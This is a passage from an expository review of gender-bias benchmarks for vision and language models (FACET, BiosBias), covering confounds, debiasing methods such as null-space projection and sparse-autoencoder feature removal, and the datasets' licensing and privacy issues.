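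Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests often measure models' responses to spurious features rather than gender bias. Their experiments show that the scores depend on context, but not that context caused the original gap between women and men. Blurring can also change a score by making the picture harder to interpret. A researcher could test whether context caused the gap by swapping the backgrounds in pictures of female and male nurses and checking whether the gap shrinks or reverses.

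The comparison with lighting is also weak evidence. Lighting may have mattered less because the researchers changed it less. The mildest brightness change was at most 10 steps on a 255-step scale, which most viewers would barely notice, while even the mildest blur removes a lot of detail.

Some objects are legitimate evidence of a person's occupation. A stethoscope helps to identify a doctor, and a model that ignored it would be worse at classifying occupations. An object distorts the gender gap only if it appears more often with one gender in the same occupation. The researchers warn that removing every feature correlated with gender could remove useful information. They recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it shifts when the context changes.

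### Photographs with edited faces

The opposite approach is to keep the scene and change the person. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes FOCUS, a dataset built from 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. A Google image model edited the face in each photograph to produce ten versions, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders, for a total of 480 images. The clothes, pose and background are meant to stay the same across the ten versions.

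Changing only the face affected the models' judgements. In paired comparisons, they more often chose the male version as the higher earner and the female version as safer to approach. They also gave higher salary estimates for men when shown a single picture. Gender therefore directly affects these judgements. However, the tests cover income, education, safety and salary, not occupation recognition.

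The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on FOCUS with those on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs. They calculated an index of how far the salary estimates for each gender differed from the estimates for everyone. For men, the index was 11.7 on VisBias and 4.7 on FOCUS; for women, it was 7.5 and 4.2. The lower values on FOCUS fit the idea that clothing and setting add to the differences in ordinary photographs, but the two sets also show different people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of context.

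Editing can produce mismatched pictures, in which a face edited to look female sits on a body that looks male, or the reverse. The gender difference in estimated salary was 14.8% for these pictures and 11.2% for the others. The mismatch seems to exaggerate the difference but does not account for all of it.

The edits also changed more than race and gender. About 12% of the versions had a different facial expression from most other versions of the same photograph, and the researchers acknowledge that the edits can change perceived age, hair or collars. The edits also depend on how the editing model depicts a typical woman or man, so the model's stereotypes can affect the test. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing for this reason.

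Editing only the face also keeps clothes, body shape and setting fixed, so it misses most of what matters in FACET, where faces are blurred. A model that doesn't respond to faces could still have large gaps on FACET. The computer-generated pairs in *GenderBias-VL* are closer to an occupation test, but they lack the variety of real photographs.

### Gendered category names

The names of FACET's categories are another possible confound. Six of the 52 end in "-man": boatman, craftsman, fireman, horseman, lawman and repairman. "Waiter" is also traditionally masculine. In zero-shot classification, these names are part of CLIP's input. If CLIP matches the word "fireman" to pictures of men better than to pictures of women, a female firefighter gets a lower score than a man in the same uniform. The measured gap would then depend partly on which word the tester chose.

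The effect could spread to categories with neutral names, because CLIP picks from all 52 names for each photograph. If it associates "craftsman" and "repairman" with men, it may give those labels to male laborers or electricians, which would lower the true positive rate for men in those jobs. A masculine name could therefore make one occupation's gap more negative and another's more positive.

Gustafson and colleagues' published gaps for CLIP do not show a consistent effect of gendered occupation names. CLIP recognised male craftsmen and lawmen more often than female ones, but recognised female horsemen more often than male ones. This does not rule out an effect, since CLIP might have favoured women even more with a neutral word such as "rider". FACET has too few women labelled as firemen, the most obvious case, for a reliable comparison.

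The wording around the category name probably does not solve the problem. When Gustafson and colleagues tested the detector Detic, they put the neutral phrase "a person who is a" before each name, but "a person who is a fireman" still contains a masculine word.

A direct test would be to run CLIP twice on the same photographs, first with the original names and then with alternatives such as "firefighter", "police officer" and "repair technician". Any change in the gender gap would come from the words, since the photographs would be identical. The alternatives would need to be chosen carefully, because "police officer" differs from "lawman" in meaning and familiarity as well as gender. Testers could reduce this problem by trying several neutral terms for each category, or by comparing matched pairs such as "craftsman" and "craftswoman".

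Models trained on ImageNet-21k offer a second check because they classify photographs without processing the category names as text. If such a model had the same gap for craftsmen as CLIP, the word "craftsman" would be an unlikely explanation. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because the two models were also trained on different pictures.

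## Tests of methods that remove gender cues

Researchers also use BiosBias and FACET to test ways of making a model rely less on gender. They use the occupation labels to check whether the altered model still recognizes occupations, and the gender labels to check whether its predictions still depend on gender. This makes the datasets useful for interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. If researchers have correctly identified the parts that carry information about gender, removing them should make predictions depend less on gender without harming occupation recognition.

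### Null-space projection

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, iterative null-space projection, in *Null It Out* (2020). It works on the list of numbers, or vector, that represents each biography. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from these vectors. The classifier's weights form a direction *w*, and the method removes the part of each vector *x* that lies along it:

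new *x* = *x* − (*x*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

If *x* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4). Every biography's new vector has a zero component along *w*, the direction the classifier used to predict gender. Other directions usually still carry some information about gender, so the method trains a new gender classifier on the new vectors and repeats the process.

With vectors from the language model BERT, the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Accuracy rose for one of the three text representations tested (from 78.2% to 80.1%) and fell for the other two (from 78.1% to 73.0% and from 80.9% to 75.2%). Some loss is unsurprising, because a direction that separates women from men in BiosBias also partly separates nurses from surgeons.

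*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) tested a method that removes only one or two directions. Removing two kept occupation accuracy higher than null-space projection did but left larger gender gaps.

### The professor and nurse test

Null-space projection needs training data with exceptions to the link between gender and occupation, such as biographies of male nurses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test without such data. The training set contains only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the labels don't indicate whether the classifier should learn occupation or gender. Reweighting cannot help, because there are no male nurses to give extra weight to. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

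The researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the test set, the classifier got the occupation right 61.9% of the time, but its answer matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

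To find what to remove, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once, so that people can interpret each one more easily than a single neuron. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers on the training set. This produced a list of 67 features.
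2. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and judge whether it is relevant to the occupation. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses.

| Classifier | Occupation correct | Answer matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
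|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing features worked much better than removing neurons, even though the researchers chose the neurons using labels from the balanced set and chose the features by hand, without those labels. When they used the labels to choose 55 features instead, occupation accuracy was the same (88.5%), but accuracy for the worst group was lower (62.9%). Choosing features by hand can therefore remove a cue that nobody has labelled, provided that the person reading the features recognises it.

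### The score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

score = (ablated accuracy − base accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − base accuracy)

The base is the biased classifier, "ablated" is that classifier after the removal, and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended task. If accuracy were 60% for the base, 85% after the removal and 93% for the oracle, the removal would gain 25 of the 33 points between the base and the oracle, for a score of 25 / 33 = 0.76. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means that the removal lowered accuracy.

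This formula gives the results of Marks and colleagues a score of 0.86 without retraining and 1.00 with it. The score uses only average accuracy, so it can be high even when accuracy for one group is still low. Without retraining, accuracy for the worst group was 16 points below the oracle's.

Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions where the model's labels differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values are only moderate, and they are probably too high if the researchers measured them on the same 60 examples.

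A faster version leaves out the reader and removes the features that most affect a separate gender classifier. The researchers found it a good substitute for the original when comparing autoencoders. But it needs gender labels, so it no longer tests whether someone can find an unlabelled cue.

### Results from 2026

Scores vary enormously with the set-up. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-70M, removing 20 gender-related features each time. Their best method, boosting, trains eight autoencoders in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. They tested four pairs of occupations, with men in the first and women in the second:

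| Occupations | One large autoencoder | Boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Boosting scored best for every pair, but all the scores are close to zero. With the base and oracle accuracies from the 2024 test, a score of 0.066 would be a gain of about two percentage points. The 2024 experiment removed 55 features from many places in the network, so removing 20 from one layer probably left most of the information about gender intact. The professor and nurse pair had the highest score, which suggests that results for that pair may overstate how well a method works.

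*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to two larger Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It also introduced CircuitLasso, which uses a regression on recorded activations to find the features that best predict the classifier's target. A person still has to pick out which of these features relate to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, the automatic step took 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for the 2024 method.

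The paper reports accuracies, which convert to these scores:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2024 method, retrained | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

On the Gemma models, most of the improvement came from retraining. After the 2024 method removed features from Gemma-2-9B, the classifier's answers matched gender only 52.8% of the time, close to the ideal 50%, but its occupation accuracy was just 77.1%. These figures imply that its accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from about 99% to about 80%. Removing the features eliminated the gender cue but also damaged the evidence about occupation.

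Retraining repaired the damage without bringing the gender cue back. It may have used only male professors and female nurses, as in the original test. In that case, the classifier could have relied on gender again if the remaining features still made that easy. But its answers matched gender only 51.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the removal had worked.

The concept bottleneck classifies each biography by how similar its representation is to a list of concepts, without using sparse autoencoders. On Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 96.0% and 96.9% for the two retrained methods. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91.5%, equal to the better of those two. The advantage of sparse autoencoders on the largest model is therefore small, and it is uncertain because the paper gives no margins of error.

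### Debiasing Llama models

Lin and colleagues altered Meta's Llama models themselves and tested them on all the occupations in a reduced version of BiosBias. They looked for neurons that contribute to bias among those just before the model's last layer, which turns activations into word predictions. Their forward method finds the neurons that matter most when the model guesses the gender of, for example, "this sensitive person". The backward method finds those that contribute most to differences between the words the model predicts for men and for women. Both methods then set the chosen neurons to a constant value.

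The table compares them with two methods that change only the prompt. In Self-Debiasing, the model first explains which answers rely on invalid assumptions, then answers. DDP uses prompts based on a causal analysis of bias in training data. The overall gap is the absolute difference between the true positive rates for women and men across all occupations. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Overall gap | Root mean square gap |
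|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, unaltered | 72.4% | 6.05 | 28.5 |
| Self-Debiasing | 76.5% | 5.54 | 25.9 |
| DDP | 77.1% | 5.72 | 30.4 |
| Forward | 73.4% | 5.86 | 26.4 |
| Backward | 71.2% | 1.39 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2, unaltered | 71.5% | 4.50 | 25.6 |
| Self-Debiasing | 70.7% | 5.44 | 30.2 |
| DDP | 54.9% | 1.20 | 29.1 |
| Forward | 77.3% | 2.38 | 14.9 |
| Backward | 75.0% | 1.02 | 10.5 |

The backward method had the best results on both models. On Llama-3.1, it cut the root mean square gap by more than three-quarters but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On Llama-3.2, it reduced the gap and raised accuracy.

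DDP had mixed results on both models. On Llama-3.2, it cut the overall gap to 1.20 points, almost as low as with the backward method, but accuracy fell by 16.6 points and the root mean square gap grew.

Even the backward method's result on Llama-3.2 is mixed, since the gap between the model's accuracy for women and for men grew from 6.2 to 9.4 points. The published overall accuracy of 75.0% also looks slightly too high. It should be about 74.3%, given the mix of women and men that the unaltered model's figures imply.

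### Gender-related attention heads in CLIP

For images, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* searched the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP's encoder for the source of gender disparities, using 42 FACET categories. The encoder has 384 attention heads, which each combine information from different parts of a picture. The researchers compared each head's average output for an occupation with CLIP's representations of words for that occupation and for different genders. They selected heads whose output was clearly associated with one gender and also related to the occupation.

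They neutralised each selected head by replacing its output with its average over all the photographs, so that it no longer responded to the individual picture. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0, when CLIP's predictions for an occupation are distributed identically for women and men, to 1. Neutralising four heads reduced the average V across the 19 of 42 categories with significant gender disparities from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left the average V at 0.381.

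The effect was much larger in some occupations:

| Category | Women recognised | Men recognised | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, before | 13.4% | 37.2% | −23.8 points |
| Doctor, after | 29.6% | 38.3% | −8.7 points |
| Craftsman, before | 31.6% | 41.5% | −9.9 points |
| Craftsman, after | 41.1% | 38.6% | +2.5 points |

A single head in the last layer produced almost 90% of the reduction in Cramér's V for each of these categories. But after the removal, accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. CLIP had labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, and the same tendency to label women as nurses had probably helped it classify female nurses correctly. Of the 19 categories, 11 gained accuracy, seven lost it and one stayed the same. The researchers present the removal as a way to locate bias rather than to fix it.

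The selection thresholds came from a search of 2,400 combinations for the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy. The search used the same photographs as the test, and FACET's licence may not allow this kind of tuning. The search alone is unlikely to explain the fall in bias, which is more than nine times the standard deviation among the random removals. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that removing bias makes CLIP more accurate, because it is only about two standard deviations above the random average and the search had already excluded any combination that lowered accuracy.

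The same approach failed for age. Neutralising three age-related heads lowered the average only from 0.224 to 0.222, and the age disparity for guards, the largest in the study, grew slightly.

### A closed-form method

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* changes CLIP's final representations of images and text instead of its internal parts. The method is "closed-form" because a formula gives the answer directly, without training. The language model GPT-5 first writes male and female versions of each prompt, such as "a photo of a male doctor". The difference between CLIP's average representations of the two versions defines a gender direction, much like *w* in null-space projection.

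Removing everything along that direction can also remove useful meaning, so the method removes only part of the gender component. It stops when the fraction of the component that remains equals the loss of meaning as a fraction of what complete removal would cause. For example, if a representation of length 1 has a gender component of 0.6, the formula reduces that component to about 0.24, which leaves 40% of it and causes 40% of the loss from complete removal.

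On 18 FACET categories, the closed-form method reduced the mean absolute gap from 8.9 to 8.3 points and the largest gap from 49.8 to 47.5. More than 90% of the mean gap therefore remained. Macro F1 barely changed, falling from 70.8 to 70.7. PRISM, a rival method that requires training, reduced the mean gap slightly more, to 8.1, but lowered macro F1 to 69.0.

### Whether improvements carry over

A method that works on one dataset may do little on another. Lin and colleagues found their neurons with short template sentences, so the BiosBias results are themselves a test of transfer. They also tested the methods on StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped word to one that contradicts the stereotype (ideally 50% of the time), and WinoBias, which measures how much more often it chooses a stereotyped pronoun (ideally a difference of 0). The results for gender with Llama-3.1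 were:

| Method | StereoSet | WinoBias | BiosBias, root mean square gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Self-Debiasing | 78.0% | 71.2 | 25.9 |
| Forward | 68.8% | 5.1 | 26.4 |
| Backward | 69.8% | 1.0 | 6.5 |

The forward method removed 80% of the WinoBias difference but only 7% of the BiosBias gap. Self-Debiasing slightly reduced the BiosBias gap but nearly tripled the WinoBias difference. Testing either method on only one of these datasets could have led to a wrong conclusion about its effect on the other dataset.

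Image methods have a similar problem. The closed-form paper also tested FairerCLIP and SFID, two methods trained on labelled photographs of faces. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they reduced the largest gap in recognising hair colour by more than three points. On FACET, where the photographs show whole people in varied settings, the mean gender gap rose slightly, from 8.9 points to 9.2 with one method and 9.3 with the other. The paper attributes the failure to the narrow range of the training photographs.

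The professor and nurse test is also limited to two of the 28 occupations, and the oracle's accuracy of 93% or more shows that they are easy to tell apart. Removing gender-related features could do more damage to a classifier that separates surgeons from physicians, who have much more in common. The test's training set is far more gender-imbalanced than BiosBias as a whole, in which 45% of professors are women.

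The binary labels also limit what the test can detect. The test set is balanced only by the pronouns in the biographies, so a good score shows that the classifier no longer separates people by that label. It does not show how the classifier treats people who use "they", or whether it responds to signs of ethnicity or age. It also does not show whether gender gaps would close, since they can remain even when a classifier does not use gender. Researchers could test this by choosing the features using only biographies of professors and nurses, removing those features from a classifier for all 28 occupations, and measuring the gender gaps in the other 26.

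## Licences, access and personal data

The terms for testing or tuning models on FACET differ greatly from those for BiosBias. Meta licenses FACET's photographs and labels under restrictive terms. The BiosBias code has a permissive licence, but neither Microsoft nor the dataset's creators wrote the biographies that the code collects.

### FACET's published terms

Anyone who downloads FACET must first accept a custom licence. According to Meta's public summary, the licence lets people use the images and annotations only to measure or evaluate the robustness and fairness of vision models, and "solely on a non-commercial and research basis". Gustafson and colleagues state that nobody may train models on any of the annotations, including the occupation labels.

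The summary leaves out practical matters, such as whether users may print example photographs in a paper or share a subset with another team. Meta refers users to the full licence in the download agreement for these details.

Meta's online catalogue, *Datasets*, still listed FACET on 5 December 2026, more than three years after the dataset's release. The listing does not guarantee that the download works, so anyone planning a study would need to test it first.

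### Two licences for the same photographs

Every FACET photograph also belongs to SA-1B, which has its own licence. Meta's *SA-1B Dataset* (2023) lists training as an intended use. A researcher can therefore apparently train a model on a photograph from the SA-1B download but not on the same photograph from the FACET download. The table compares FACET's published terms with Meta's *SA-1B Dataset Research License*:

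| Use or condition | SA-1B | FACET |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial research | Allowed | Allowed for evaluating robustness and fairness |
| Training a model | Allowed for non-commercial research | Prohibited |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Surveillance, biometric processing, identifying people | Prohibited | Not in the summary |
| Deleting the images | Within three months of the end of the research | Not in the summary |
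| Enforcement by the photo company | Allowed | Not in the summary |

The SA-1B licence reserves Meta's right to offer the same photographs on a second set of terms, but the photo company that supplied them can enforce the SA-1B terms directly against a user.

FACET's full licence probably contains similar conditions. Meta's evaluation-only licence for Bouquet, a text and audio dataset, also bans surveillance, biometric processing and attempts to identify people. It mentions "person attributes and person classes", terms that fit FACET much better than Bouquet, so Meta may have adapted it from FACET's licence or a similar one. This is only indirect evidence of what FACET's users may do.

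FACET's photographs overlap with those in SA-1B, so a model trained on SA-1B may have been trained on every picture in FACET. The model could not have learned the answers directly from SA-1B, which has no occupation labels or captions, but it might still do better on pictures it was trained on. Before comparing a model with others, testers should check whether it was trained on SA-1B.

The deletion rule could also make old results harder to check. A researcher who has deleted the SA-1B images must download them again to investigate an error, and Meta may stop distributing them at any time. If FACET's full licence has the same rule, repeating an old FACET test also depends on Meta keeping the download available.

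### Four possible uses of FACET

A university researcher who measures a model's gender gaps for a paper is using FACET as Meta intended. Editing the photographs is less clearly allowed. The SA-1B licence lets researchers modify the masks and other metadata, but they may only access and copy the photographs, with no changes except those needed for a new file format or medium. FACET's summary does not cover editing, so a researcher should read the full terms before swapping backgrounds for a counterfactual test.

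A company that wants to audit a product before selling it is probably outside the terms, because the audit would measure fairness for a commercial purpose. Meta granted no additional rights when it said at FACET's launch that it looked forward to "practitioners" as well as researchers using the dataset to evaluate their models, though the statement may have given companies a different impression. Meta's own FACET test of DINOv2, a model it released for commercial use, does not set a precedent, because Meta is the licensor.

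The rules are less clear when a company's research team publishes the gender gaps of a model that the company also sells. FACET's summary does not define "non-commercial". The SA-1B licence excludes uses "primarily intended for or directed toward" a commercial purpose, and by that standard the purpose of the work would matter more than the researcher's employer. The company would need to read FACET's full licence or ask Meta.

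A company could use FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, for some audits. Its licence allows evaluation for research and commercial purposes, according to Sony AI's *Data Card*. But FHIBE has no occupation labels, so it cannot replace FACET in a test of whether a model recognises female and male nurses equally often.

FACET's published terms do not make clear whether a researcher may use the dataset to choose a setting for a debiasing method. For example, a researcher might try 20 strengths of the method and keep the one with the smallest gender gap on FACET. Each measurement is an evaluation, and no model trains on FACET labels, but the labels still help determine the final model, much as validation data do in ordinary model development.

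In its launch announcement, Meta encouraged researchers to "monitor the impact of mitigations", which covers measuring a model before and after debiasing, but it did not mention choosing between 20 versions of a model. A published study that involved such a choice did not necessarily break the terms, because the full licence may define evaluation broadly or Meta may have given permission.

Even if the licence allows it, choosing the setting with the best FACET score tends to exaggerate how well that setting performs. If all 20 settings were equally fair and each score had an independent chance error of 1 percentage point, the best-scoring setting would look about 1.9 points better than it was. In practice the exaggeration would be smaller, because the settings are tested on the same photographs and so share some errors. The researcher can avoid both the legal question and the exaggerated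 result by choosing the setting on another dataset and running FACET once at the end.

FACET's labels and images may be used only for evaluation. Fine-tuning a model on the labels is clearly prohibited, even for academic research and even if the aim is to make the model fairer. Training on the images without the labels is also prohibited. For non-commercial research, a researcher could instead take photographs from SA-1B and label the occupations independently. To keep FACET useful as a test, the researcher would also have to remove the photographs that FACET uses from the training set.

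### Who can license the biographies

According to LabHC, Microsoft's BiosBias repository is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The licence covers the code. Microsoft does not have to license the biographies, because users extract them from Common Crawl on their own computers.

LabHC's copy on Hugging Face contains the texts themselves and is also marked MIT. That label probably does not cover the biographies, because nobody can license rights they do not hold. Copyright in a biography normally belongs to its writer or the writer's employer, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cannot be sure who the writers were. They found the texts by searching web archives, which did not give them the writers' permission to relicense them.

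Research on the biographies may still be lawful. Some may be too short or factual for copyright to protect, and many countries have exceptions, such as fair use in the United States and the European Union's text and data mining rules. But an exception that lets researchers copy texts for analysis may not let them publish the whole collection. A company that wants to build a product with the biographies should not rely on the MIT label alone.

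coastalcph marks its medical subset with a different licence, Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0. Users must credit the source, avoid commercial use and share any adaptations under the same licence.

| Version | Contents | Marked licence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's repository | Code | MIT |
| LabHC's copy | Biographies and labels | MIT |
| coastalcph's subset | Medical biographies, labels and human rationales | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |

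The same dentist's biography can therefore be marked as free for commercial use in one copy and for non-commercial use only in another. The labels do not formally conflict, because the MIT licence lets people add stricter terms to their own versions. But the subset's creators did not write the biographies either, so their licence most clearly covers what they added, such as the human rationales for 100 of the texts.

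### Biographies lost in rebuilding

LabHC says its copy is smaller because some biographies were unavailable, although its figure of 5,557 is probably a calculation error. It does not explain why any were unavailable. Microsoft's code may be one cause, because it processes many archive files at once with a software package that can stop a task after a time limit. A user with a slow connection could therefore lose records that another user gets. Changes to Common Crawl's files could have the same effect.

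If the records are missing at random, their loss hardly affects the gender gaps. Even a loss of 5,557 biographies would remove, on average, less than one of the roughly 53 female DJs in the test set. The loss would matter more if it were concentrated in one occupation, for example because a missing file contained a directory of yoga teachers.

Rebuilding the dataset can cause a more serious problem if it also changes which people are in the training and test sets. Suppose two teams each split their version at random in the original 65/10/25 proportions. About 65% of the first team's test biographies will be in the second team's training set. A researcher who downloads the second team's classifier and tests it on the first team's test set would mostly be testing it on biographies it was trained on.

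The same model could get different results on the two test sets, even if neither team trained it. The test sets would share only about a quarter of their biographies, so the model's gender gap for DJs could differ between them by up to about 18 points through chance alone. A difference of 10 points between two papers would therefore be weak evidence that one model is fairer than the other.

The record fields that Microsoft describes do not include a permanent identifier. Researchers could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the exact text, for each biography in their test set. Other teams could then select the same biographies without anyone redistributing them. This works only if both versions have identical text, since a single extra space changes the hash.

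### The people in BiosBias

Each of Microsoft's records includes the full biography, which usually starts with the person's name and may give their employer, university and city. LabHC's copy omits the first sentence, and usually the full name with it, but this does not make people anonymous. One sample text from coastalcph gives the neighbourhood and city where a dentist works and the name of the clinic, which includes a doctor's full name. Scrubbing does not make people anonymous either, because it leaves in workplaces and other details.

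De-Arteaga and colleagues do not describe asking anyone for consent. People usually publish a professional biography to attract clients, readers or employers, which doesn't mean they agreed to let strangers copy it into a dataset or a program label their gender. European data protection law treats information about an identifiable person as personal data even when it is public, though it has some exemptions for research. It also gives extra protection to information about religious beliefs, which the label "pastor" can reveal.

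Microsoft gives an email address for questions about its code of conduct but describes no procedure for people who want to be removed from the dataset. Deleting a biography from a website does not help, because the code reads snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2018. Someone who wants to be removed would have to contact Common Crawl, everyone who hosts a copy and any researcher who has saved one. A person who has changed their name and gender since 2018 could therefore remain in BiosBias under the old ones.

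### The people in FACET

Meta relied on the photo company's assurances about notifying the people in the photographs and getting their consent where required. These assurances do not show how many people consented or what they agreed to. Someone who agreed to the sale of a photograph did not necessarily agree to let strangers judge their gender presentation, age and skin tone. Some of the categories are also sensitive because they suggest something about a person's health ("patient") or religion ("prayer").

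Sony AI's FHIBE, by contrast, uses photographs of people who consented in writing and reported their own pronouns, age and skin tone. Annotators also marked bystanders who had not consented. This took much more work per person, and FHIBE has only about 4% as many people as FACET.

Face blurring gives the people in FACET some protection, but a friend might still recognise them by their clothes, tattoos or workplace. The SA-1B licence adds protection by banning attempts to identify anyone. The ban also stops researchers from finding these people and asking their gender, which would be the most direct way to check FACET's gender labels.

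Gustafson and colleagues told the annotators that nobody would train a model on protected attributes such as gender presentation and skin tone. Anyone who did so would break that promise as well as the licence. The researchers did not tell the annotators how Meta would release their labels, and the annotators cannot withdraw them.

Users can report objectionable images, and Meta has promised to remove any objectionable content it finds. Gustafson and colleagues do not describe a process for people who object to a label or to being in FACET. Such a person could write to Meta's address for reporting problems, but would first have to find their picture among 31,702 photographs without names. The online explorer that Meta launched with the dataset could make the search easier.

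Removing an image from the download does not delete the copies that researchers already have. It can also noticeably change the results for small cells, such as the seven female electricians. Testers should therefore report when they downloaded FACET and how many people were in each cell.
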